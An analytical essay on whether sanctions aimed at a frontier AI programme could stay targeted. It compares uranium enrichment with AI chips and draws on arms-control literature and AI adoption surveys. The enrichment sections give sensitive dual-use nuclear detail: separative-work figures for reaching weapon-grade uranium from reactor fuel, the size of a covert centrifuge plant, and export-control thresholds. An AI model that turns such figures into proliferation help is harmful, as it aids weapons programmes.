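# Whether AI's place in the civilian economy prevents targeted sanctions

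## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on a foreign state, firm or person for political ends. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or knowledge abroad, or selling to listed foreign buyers. Lawyers tend to separate the two because an export control may stand for decades as routine security policy, while a sanction usually responds to something the target has done, but in practice they overlap. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a proposal for an American doctrine of economic pressure, counts financial sanctions, export controls and tariffs as sanctions whenever a government uses them to apply political pressure. This broad definition suits AI because a campaign against another state's AI programme would very likely start with controls on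 computer chips.

A comprehensive sanction shuts off most of a country's trade, while a targeted sanction restricts named people, firms, goods or activities in the hope of sparing everyone else.

Sanctions against a frontier AI programme might not stay targeted, and could spread into economic warfare against the target's whole economy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which developers train on very large amounts of computing power. The chips, cloud services and engineers behind these models also serve banks, hospitals and factories. By contrast, a plant that enriches uranium (concentrates the isotope that reactors and bombs need) can lose its foreign suppliers with little effect on ordinary life.

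### Why governments turned to targeted sanctions

The United Nations Security Council used economic sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and voted for them twelve times in the 1990s. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011) attributes the shift toward targeted sanctions largely to one of those cases, the embargo on Iraq. Iraq's GDP fell by roughly half, and the price of a family's monthly food rose 250-fold in five years. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, although most policymakers had expected a coup, and he obstructed the weapons inspectors. The UN's relief scheme, Oil for Food, ended in a corruption scandal.

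Researchers argued that a broad embargo hurts the politically weak most and lets an authoritarian ruler hand out scarce goods to the people who keep him in office. This reasoning favors targeting those people directly by freezing their assets, refusing them visas and stopping their luxury imports and arms. From 1998, the Swiss, German and Swedish governments held a series of conferences on how to do this well. According to Sanctions and Security's *Getting Smarter About Sanctions* (2012), every Security Council sanctions case after 1994 took the targeted form.

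Drezner finds that targeted sanctions seem to harm the population less than broader ones, but are no better at winning concessions and often worse. In one count he cites, arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time. Targeted sanctions appealed to governments partly because they put little burden on the sanctioning states and drew little criticism, so governments could keep them going indefinitely.

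Many of these measures targeted people. A travel ban on a general, for example, doesn't require anyone to decide which technologies are civilian. Sanctions on a weapons programme, however, target an activity and the things that supply it, so somebody has to decide which things those are.

### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

The terms for that decision come from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Much of what they argued over was dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Scholars of that effort distinguish a strategic embargo, which withholds items of direct military use and lets other trade continue, from economic warfare, which withholds goods to weaken the economy that supports the military.

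Suppose a country can make enough basic integrated circuits for its army but not for its factories. A strategic embargo would let it import more, because its army already has enough, while economic warfare would block those imports. But even a strategic embargo would withhold the know-how for making these circuits if that know-how could also lead to better circuits for missiles.

The line is less firm than this suggests. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies, with a strategic embargo as one means of waging it. He also notes that analysts disagree over whether the means or the ends define the term. In both world wars, governments tried to limit their embargoes to war-related goods but ended up embargoing almost everything, because very few commodities are irrelevant to a war. That history is a reason to judge sanctions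 by their effects as well as their aims, since a measure against one activity that cripples a whole economy harms the people living in it whatever its purpose.

### The five steps

If most states agreed to limit frontier AI and one built it anyway, the others might consider sanctions. At least one detailed proposal covers this situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Against states that stay outside, the coalition would begin with export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, move on to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and keep stronger measures in reserve. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025),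 a talk on an earlier draft, suggests treating holdouts as pariah states like North Korea, with visa bans and asset freezes.

The argument that such sanctions could not stay narrow runs like this:

1. A targeted sanction needs a boundary between the forbidden activity and ordinary life.
2. Uranium enrichment has such a boundary.
3. Frontier AI does not.
4. Without a boundary, the sanctioning states must either let the forbidden activity through or hit ordinary life as well.
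5. They will therefore drift toward economic warfare.

No single text seems to state all five steps as an argument about sanctions. The steps come from different writers who had other purposes, mostly to show that arms control or global monitoring would fail for AI. The closest to a direct statement is Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which has a table that marks nuclear technology as separable, at the point of enrichment, and AI as inseparable. Dasdan concludes that a state could stop military AI only by stopping economic AI, which would wreck its productivity. The table deserves little weight as evidence because it records one author's judgement, not measurements.

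Dasdan also draws a different line from the treaty. He separates military from civilian AI, while Scher and colleagues separate very large training runs from everything else, and would leave existing models and narrow applications such as self-driving cars alone. A wholly civilian chatbot company could still be restricted under the treaty if it did very large training runs. So even if nobody can separate military from civilian AI, it might still be possible to separate frontier training from the ordinary use of AI.

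### Uranium and chips

In bulk, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can track uranium to the reactor without checking how people use the electricity, even though that electricity goes to every part of the economy. The claim about enrichment is plausible because controls can apply before the electricity reaches consumers.

AI chips have no such buffer. The chip itself does the general-purpose work, so a regulator who wants to allow only some uses has to look at the users. Scher, who favours a treaty, describes possible ways around this, such as restricting the links between groups of chips so that they can run finished models but can't efficiently train a large one together. He says this research is at an early stage.

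This contrast counts most against plans to monitor everyone's computing. A sanctioning coalition could instead stop all chip shipments to the target country, which is cruder but doesn't require inspecting workloads. Stopping shipments would harm civilian users there, and how much would depend on what else they could buy.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two scholars of defence policy, develop the contrast between AI and nuclear technology furthest in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). One of the three differences they find is generality. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI applies across whole economies, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. AI is not itself a weapon, and they expect most of its uses to be commercial or,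 within armed forces, tasks such as decision support.

They also argue that AI is less excludable, meaning that it is harder for suppliers to keep it from others. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. Horowitz and Kahn grant that its supply chain is narrow. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have carried advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have every incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Trained models are also easy to copy because they are software.

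The last difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in their strategic value. Acquiring even the oldest and crudest nuclear bomb changes how others treat a state. AI has no comparable moment of acquisition, and its value rises with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the non-proliferation regime is in effect an export cartel, and that a cartel must control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot prevent it. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies like those that oversee civil aviation and telecommunications.

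Horowitz and Kahn were writing about governance, and the three differences they identify are not equally relevant to sanctions. Generality bears directly on the missing boundary. Excludability is a separate property. The owner of a village's only well can easily cut off the water, but he can't cut off only the people he dislikes if everyone draws from the same bucket. Chips may be similar, scarce enough to withhold but too widely shared to withhold from only some users. If chips are not scarce, targets can get around both narrow and broad sanctions.

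The point about continuous value makes any threshold look arbitrary, since a model just under it is nearly as useful as one just over it. Horowitz and Kahn allow an exception for superintelligence, which they say might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven. A state that signed a treaty to prevent superintelligence would presumably take that exception seriously, and so would have less reason to accept this part of their argument.

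*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by contrast, likens AI training to uranium enrichment and proposes AI institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both activities depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate, and large data centres, like nuclear plants, are easy to spot. This comparison is about whether governments can restrict access to the inputs and detect the facilities, so it can be true even if the missing-boundary claim is too.

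The word "boundary" covers two different problems. Observers may be unable to tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, or they may be able to tell them apart but find that the economy depends on the same supplies for both.

### Denial and coercion

Sanctions can work in two ways, which the five steps do not distinguish. Denial keeps a state from getting the means to do something, while coercion imposes costs on a state until it chooses to stop. (Deterrence is the threat of such costs before the state acts.) The Iraq embargo shows that denial can work even when coercion fails. Drezner judges that it was quite effective at keeping Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction during the years when he defied the Security Council's demands on inspections. CoCom's purpose was to weaken Soviet military capabilities and, as Førland stresses, it never set out to change Soviet leaders' minds.

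The boundary between civilian and forbidden uses matters a great deal when sanctions aim at denial, because officials must decide which shipments to stop. If the same crate of chips could go to a hospital network or to a forbidden training run, they may have to stop all such shipments or none.

Sanctions meant to coerce don't require such a boundary, because they can target something unrelated to the forbidden activity. The sanctioning states can freeze the ruling family's money or refuse to buy the country's oil, and promise to relent when the training stops. So the first step of the argument is false as a general claim about targeted sanctions. States still have a reason to impose broader sanctions, since the studies Drezner reviews found that comprehensive UN sanctions coerced more effectively than targeted ones. But that reason is the wish for more leverage, which would also apply to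 an enrichment programme, so it has little to do with the difference between uranium and AI.

### From a missing boundary to economic warfare

In the fourth step, the sanctioning states must choose between sanctions that leak and sanctions that are broad. The fifth step assumes that they will choose broad ones. Even if AI has no boundary and the aim is denial, that assumption needs a reason.

CoCom is the best historical evidence, and it shows controls both broadening and leaking. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) describes controls that started out selective and grew. In the 1970s, American officials shifted their attention from finished products to design and manufacturing know-how, which serves both civilian and military production. An influential 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling even commercial computers, because they made Soviet society more ready to exploit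 advanced technology. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers in common commercial use. During détente in the 1970s, however, CoCom's members chose to let the controls leak, seeking exceptions to their own rules by the thousand each year.

Lind and Mastanduno give three causes for the growth. One, the integration of the Soviet civilian and military economies, resembles a missing boundary. The others are foreign-policy crises, which led Washington to use whatever controls were available, and domestic politics, which rewarded officials for caution. These two could widen sanctions even on a technology with a clear boundary. Sanctions on AI are therefore likely to widen somewhat whatever the facts about AI, so widening is only weak evidence that a missing boundary caused it.

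The move from the fourth step to the fifth also assumes that the sanctioning states fear the forbidden activity too much to tolerate leaks. For a treaty on superintelligence this is quite plausible. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that a project anywhere endangers everyone. A government that believed them would not let a few thousand chips through to keep trade flowing. But it might not widen its sanctions either. It could instead escalate to other means of disrupting the work, which their proposal allows. Scher mentions sabotage and air strikes as precedents from the Iranian case. These are far more dangerous than an embargo, but they can be more narrowly targeted.

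Sanctions can also affect ordinary life without amounting to economic warfare. A country without the newest AI chips might grow more slowly while still importing food, selling oil and running its banks. CoCom's European members kept to partial restrictions of this kind for forty years. If the Kremlin was bent on aggressive expansion, as Western governments believed, the logical course was to end all trade with Eastern Europe. Førland thinks they probably held back because they feared the political and economic repercussions.

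## How separable is uranium enrichment from civilian life?

Most of the world's uranium enrichment plants make fuel for civilian power stations. The argument's second step, that a clear boundary separates enrichment from ordinary life, therefore can't rest simply on a division between civilian and military equipment.

### From fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses, and only uranium-235 splits readily enough to run most reactors or sustain an explosion. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon needs about 90%.

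The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a tall hollow rotor spinning in a vacuum. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall and the lighter ones gather near the axis. A slow circulation along the rotor carries the two fractions to opposite ends, where fixed tubes draw them off.

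One centrifuge handles little gas and enriches it only slightly. A plant therefore runs many centrifuges side by side as a stage and links the stages in a chain called a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for international inspectors, gives an example in which about ten stages enrich natural uranium to 3%. The depleted uranium left at the bottom is called tails.

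To enrich uranium from 3% to 90% uranium-235, operators send the gas through more stages, or through the same ones again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* describes reactor fuel and weapons uranium as products of "precisely the same machines". By contrast, *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, refers to specially designed plants for weapons uranium. A fuel plant's pipes are laid out for low enrichment, but according to *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons*, operators can reconfigure such a plant for weapon-grade uranium fairly quickly.

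### How much work a bomb takes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which capture how much sorting a plant has done. The calculation starts with a value function for uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the natural uranium that went in, with each value multiplied by the mass of material:

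SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their uranium-235 fractions. Because enrichment loses no uranium, the feed needed for each kilogram of product, F/P, is (p − t) / (f − t).

An enrichment plant just big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make enough 90% uranium for about 26 simple bombs a year, using the common rule of thumb of 25 kg per bomb. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 193 separative work units (SWU), so 25 kg takes about 4,800 SWU. A kilogram of 4.5% reactor fuel takes only 6.2 SWU, but a large reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, which takes roughly 125,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association gives a similar figure of about 140,000 SWU for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor.

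A state that has already made reactor fuel has also done roughly three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90%, because most of the effort goes into sorting the bulk of the material at the start. About 590 kg of 4.5% uranium, or 3% of the reactor's yearly supply, contains enough uranium-235 for the 25 kg. Making that fuel takes about 3,670 SWU, and raising it to 90% takes only about 1,150 more. On paper, the one-reactor plant could do the rest in under four days, although rearranging the cascades would take extra time.

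Bomb-making capacity can also be small enough to hide. A modern European centrifuge does 40 to 100 SWU a year, so 50 to 120 of them could produce 25 kg of weapons uranium in a year. They would draw less than 30 kilowatts on average, about as much as two dozen American homes, at the 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU typical of modern plants. Most new programmes start with early designs that do far less work per machine, so a state would need thousands of them. Even so, *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons* calls secret centrifuge plants virtually impossible to find with technical intelligence.

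### Hard to distinguish, but niche

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain why governments have nevertheless managed to regulate this technology. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label explains little, and they rate technologies on two dimensions instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by four attributes:

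- physical properties, such as a warship's heavy guns and armour;
- the development process, and how far the military and civilian versions share it;
- doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how each version operates;
- the speed with which a state could convert one into the other.

Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Marginal cost matters because cheap technologies tend to spread.

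Both dimensions affect arms-control inspections. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, but if it is highly integrated, looking closely exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. A technology's position on either dimension can also change. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles.

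Vaynman and Volpe test the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Several changed category over time, so the test covers 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Prospects for arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Best |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | Modest, usually with intrusive inspections |
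| Easy to distinguish, integrated | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Modest, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, integrated (the "dead zone") | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | Worst |

Nuclear technology rates low on all four attributes of distinguishability. The same plants serve civilian and military purposes, and a weapons programme can follow the same steps as a peaceful one until it has to turn the material into a bomb. Civilian and military sites can also look alike, and conversion to military use is quick once a state has the material.

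But nuclear technology also rates low on integration. Its uses have been electricity, explosives and radioisotopes for seventy years. It is expensive and leads to few other products. Inspectors at a nuclear site therefore learn little about the rest of the country. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear programme.

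AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that it will fall into the dead zone. Any sign that an AI system is military would lie inside its software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They expect states to refuse because the same algorithms would run many other weapons and commercial products. Their prediction concerns military AI, and no coded case study supports it. They suggest that governments try to regulate the use of AI instead of its possession.

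This framework has to be extended to cover sanctions, because Vaynman and Volpe study inspections that a state agrees to admit, and sanctions do not need the target's permission. In their theory, integration matters because inspectors might see too much, whereas for sanctions it matters because people who rely on a technology suffer when foreigners stop supplying it. The two effects often go together, but a country that makes its own drones could risk exposing many secrets to inspectors while suffering little from an embargo on drones.

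They also exclude means of production and components such as microprocessors. AI chips are components of this kind, so their 29 cases provide no direct evidence about sanctions on chips.

With those limits in mind, the nuclear rating suggests why enrichment might be a good target for sanctions. A government that can't tell a fuel plant from a bomb plant can refuse to supply either. Whether enrichment is a good target then depends on how many people need the fuel plant.

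### Where the hard lines are

Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero appear to take the opposite view of nuclear technology in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They describe "hard lines" between its peaceful and military uses and find no equivalent in AI. They point out that a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. They contrast this with an AI system that helps chemists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

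Klyman and Piliero treat peaceful and military use as separable if a country can enjoy the civilian benefit without carrying out the dangerous activity. Vaynman and Volpe instead ask whether an observer could tell what the activity was for. A country with a reactor and imported fuel easily passes Klyman and Piliero's test. Once it builds its own enrichment plant, even for fuel, it has the equipment for bombs, so it fails Vaynman and Volpe's test.

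Klyman and Piliero separate civilian from military nuclear activity too sharply in places. They say that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, but Whitaker notes that some research reactors use uranium enriched above 90%, and Vaynman and Volpe list civilian reasons for reprocessing, including waste management and fuel for special reactors. They also say that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that agree not to enrich, but Britain and Japan have enrichment plants as well as nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States.

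Bomb-grade enrichment would be a poor threshold for starting sanctions. Inspectors with access can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but most of the separative work needed to reach 90% is done by the time it passes 5%. A sanctioning coalition that wanted more warning would have to act against enrichment itself, including enrichment for fuel. The useful boundary is therefore between enriching uranium and using a reactor, which are both part of the civilian nuclear industry.

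### Who needs an enrichment plant?

That boundary is workable because reactor operators can buy the enriched uranium they need from abroad. Russia's Rosatom, the European firm Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano had almost all the world's enrichment capacity in 2022. Even the United States, which has more power reactors than any other country, relies heavily on outside supply. Urenco USA's New Mexico plant meets nearly one-third of American needs, according to the company's *UUSA achieves 50 Million SWU Milestone* (2024). Urenco describes the plant as the only commercial enrichment facility operating in the country, so most of the remainder must come from abroad or from stocks.

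Enrichment is also a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, about 5% by the World Nuclear Association's estimate. If a country closed its enrichment plant and paid twice as much for the same work abroad, its nuclear power would cost roughly 5% more. Some reactors, such as Canada's Candu design, can run on natural, unenriched uranium.

A state that loses its centrifuges can still run its nuclear power plants if someone sells it fuel. Cutting off that fuel too would hurt everyone on the grid. Sanctions on enrichment stay narrow because governments leave fuel sales out of them.

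Countries can't always rely on enriched uranium from abroad. Iran was one of five countries with a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, which entitled it to some of the output, but in practice its access was restricted. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many European and American utilities tried to buy less from Russia, which had about 44% of the world's enrichment capacity. So a government that says it wants its own plant for security of supply may be sincere, but its neighbours can't tell from the plant whether that is the real reason. An international fuel bank, such as the reserve that Russia set up at Angarsk in 2010, weakens this justification by guaranteeing a supply to countries that other suppliers refuse to serve. An equivalent for computing would have to guarantee access to a product that is much less uniform than enriched uranium.

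### The parts a programme buys

Most parts in a centrifuge plant also have ordinary industrial uses, so separating enrichment from civilian industry is much harder for a customs officer than for a treaty negotiator. The rotor in a typical European machine is about 20 cm across and turns 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. Its wall moves at 520 to 730 metres per second, fast enough to burst ordinary steel. Manufacturers instead use maraging steel, a very strong alloy that also goes into aircraft parts and industrial tools, or carbon fibre, which is common in airliners and sports equipment. Vacuum pumps, which remove the air around the rotor, are also used in chip factories and freeze-drying plants. Frequency converters, which supply the motor with current that alternates much faster than the mains, are also needed in some textile machines and high-speed cutting tools.

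The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control this trade. It formed after India used plutonium from an ostensibly civilian reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. At the outset, American diplomats wanted firm limits on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but other members would promise only "restraint". All the members did agree to make nuclear exports conditional on international inspections.

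The group now keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment made especially for nuclear use, such as complete centrifuges and their rotors. Selling anything on this list triggers a requirement for inspections. Its dual-use list covers industrial goods that could contribute significantly to a nuclear weapons programme. Members adopted the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret programme relied on imported industrial equipment.

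The dual-use list excludes most industrial goods by setting performance thresholds. A centrifuge rotor at 50,000 revolutions a minute turns about 830 times a second, so its motor needs current at around 830 hertz, while mains electricity runs at 50 or 60. The list covers frequency converters that can operate at 600 hertz or more with tight frequency control. Most factories' converters fall outside these limits, but a mill that needs a controlled one must satisfy a licensing official about its intended use. Thresholds can't show whether a buyer is telling the truth, so officials have to judge that themselves.

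Vaynman and Volpe briefly rate a few examples when they explain why they exclude components. They rate vacuum pumps as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Judged by its parts, an enrichment programme looks much like an AI programme. The difference is that the most demanding parts for enrichment lie at the edge of the normal market, where a performance limit affects relatively few other buyers. Banning all vacuum pumps would be close to economic warfare, but requiring a licence for a few unusually powerful ones is a nuisance to some laboratories and factories.

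Analysts disagree about whether these controls stop anyone. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) traces how centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* emphasises that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make the machines alone and depended on illicit foreign purchases. If so, suppliers could have hindered them by withholding those goods. But R. Scott Kemp, who examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, argued in 2014 that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials.

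The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A state may buy foreign parts because they save years, yet still be able to build cruder machines without them. Supply controls would then delay a programme with little harm to civilians, but a determined government could eventually succeed despite them. Its opponents would have to decide whether to add pressure unrelated to centrifuge parts, as Iran's opponents did when they extended sanctions to its oil and banks.

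## How deeply is frontier AI embedded in the civilian economy?

Sanctions can single out enrichment because few people outside the nuclear industry depend on enrichment centrifuges. The third step of the argument is that frontier AI is different because banks, hospitals and factories depend on the chips, data centres and engineers behind it. Vaynman and Volpe call this property "integration". They predicted that AI would be highly integrated but did not measure how integrated it is.

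Measuring how deeply frontier AI is embedded in the civilian economy requires knowing how much of the economy uses AI and how much of each input goes to frontier training. Statistical offices now publish good figures on use. The share of inputs is much harder to establish, because the companies that own the chips rarely publish how they divide them between frontier training and other uses.

### How many firms use AI

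Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the end of July it was 22%, four points higher than at the start of the year, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). AI use was much more common among firms in information (about 40% in May) and in finance and insurance (34%) than among retailers (14%).

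Older American figures are lower, partly because the Bureau asked a narrower question until November 2025. It asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used answers to that question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%. The figures since January all use the newer wording and have risen, so any slump did not last.

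*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% did when weighted by employment, which counts large firms more heavily. Workers also use AI before their employers adopt it. The Federal Reserve (2026) contrasts the Census figure with a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work.

Germany's figures are higher. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from the national statistical office, Destatis, reports that 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 73% did. The American survey includes the smallest firms, which use AI least, so the two countries' figures are not directly comparable.

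China has set official targets for the spread of AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued a guideline called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), new-generation smart devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A translation of the guideline by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same figure for 2027. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that Beijing has given no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. The targets are therefore better evidence of what the government wants than of how much Chinese industry will depend on AI. It would probably see an embargo on AI chips as an attack on its economic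 plans, whatever the sanctioning states said about frontier training.

### What firms would lose

These surveys count the firms that use AI, but a firm can use AI every day without needing it much. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks they already do. In a February survey that Tran cites, about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. The Census Bureau's definition of AI also includes machine learning and voice recognition, which have been common for a decade or more and seldom need a frontier model.

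Generative AI is used more widely in information and communication and in finance than in the hospitals and factories that feature heavily in warnings about AI sanctions. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) analyses a survey of about 15,000 German workplaces from the second half of 2025. It finds that 59% of workplaces in information and communication and 50% in finance and insurance used generative AI, compared with 13% to 15% in health care, construction, hospitality and transport. Losing the technology that autumn would have temporarily disrupted software firms and banks, while most clinics and building sites would have carried on much as before.

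That may soon change. The same survey found that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to nearly 25% in 2025. Sanctions that do little damage in their first year could do much more in their fifth if firms or their competitors abroad have rebuilt their work around AI by then.

Friedrich and Kagerl also asked what kind of model each workplace used, allowing more than one answer. Among workplaces using generative AI, 90% used generally available tools, 16% bought models and trained them further on their own data, and 6% developed their own. About a quarter of all workplaces used generative AI, so only about 1.5% of all workplaces were developing a model of any size, and hardly any of those models can have been near the frontier.

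Almost all of the civilian economy needs access to trained models but doesn't need to train them. A bank can use a model without training it, just as a reactor operator can use fuel without running centrifuges. The problem is that the bank's model runs on the same kind of chip that was used to train it.

### Chips

Most chips have nothing to do with AI. The world's factories ship roughly a trillion semiconductors a year, largely simple parts for cars, phones and appliances, while the high-end chips in AI data centres number in the millions. An embargo on these high-end chips leaves the rest of the electronics trade alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. Export officials would have to set thresholds to do this.

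The division is much less clear among the AI chips themselves, because a widely used chip such as the Nvidia H100 can both train a model and run it. During training, the chip adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. When someone later asks the model a question, the chip uses those parameters to work out a reply. If the chips are already in a suitable cluster, the operator can switch between the two tasks in minutes or hours by loading different software.

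A rough calculation shows how computing might divide between training a language model and running it. For the usual kind of model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Running the model therefore uses more computing in total than training did once it has handled about three times as many tokens as its training data contained.

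Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with 500 billion parameters, which implies about 170 trillion tokens of training data. Running the model would have used as much computing as training it after about 500 trillion tokens. A service that handled two trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 250 days, so training would account for most of the computing only if the developer replaced the model sooner. Failed experiments increase the computing used for training, while running a model takes extra chip time because chips usually do less useful work per hour when they serve customers. Neither use is therefore likely to be negligible, and the balance can change within a year.

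### Data centres

Mint puts expected spending on AI infrastructure at $5 trillion between now and 2030. Investors would hardly put up that much unless they expected businesses and consumers to pay for the services the data centers run after training. Most of the capacity therefore has a civilian purpose, even where the owner also trains frontier models.

Few users of AI need the kind of site that frontier training requires. Sastry and colleagues write that large-scale development uses thousands of specialised chips in one high-performance cluster, usually in a single large data centre because communication between distant sites wastes time. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions American universities that own 100 to 300 H100s for research. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, a university with 300 of them would need about 130 years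 for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 100 days, a government would have to borrow the chips of nearly 500 such universities and connect them. Owners of small clusters could therefore keep their chips with little risk of contributing to a run of that size.

A frontier cluster's size also makes it easy to find. About 145,000 H100s would do the same run in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, they would draw about 200 megawatts. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on less than 30 kilowatts. The cluster would draw several thousand times as much power, which makes it easier to detect than the plant.

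Locating a computing cluster doesn't reveal what it is used for. Sastry and colleagues note that large-scale deployment, like training, takes thousands of chips in large data centres, so a satellite photograph of a 200-megawatt site would not show whether it was running a chatbot or training a model. Inspecting the equipment inside would help little, because InfiniBand, a fast networking technology that links chips in many training clusters, also speeds up data transfers for company databases, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. Switching a site from serving customers to training models is still harder than switching a single chip. A company that serves customers from many smaller buildings may have enough chips in total but lack the connections to train one model on them, and installing those connections could take months. The owner of a data centre that rents out computing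 may also not know what a customer is training.

### Researchers

Labour statistics do not separate the engineers who can manage a frontier training run from those who build fraud filters or teach programming. The German survey suggests that few employers need frontier engineers directly, since few workplaces develop models. Ordinary firms need more basic skills. In South Dakota, Tran reports, most of the 40 businesses and other applicants seeking state training grants by the end of July wanted basic AI literacy.

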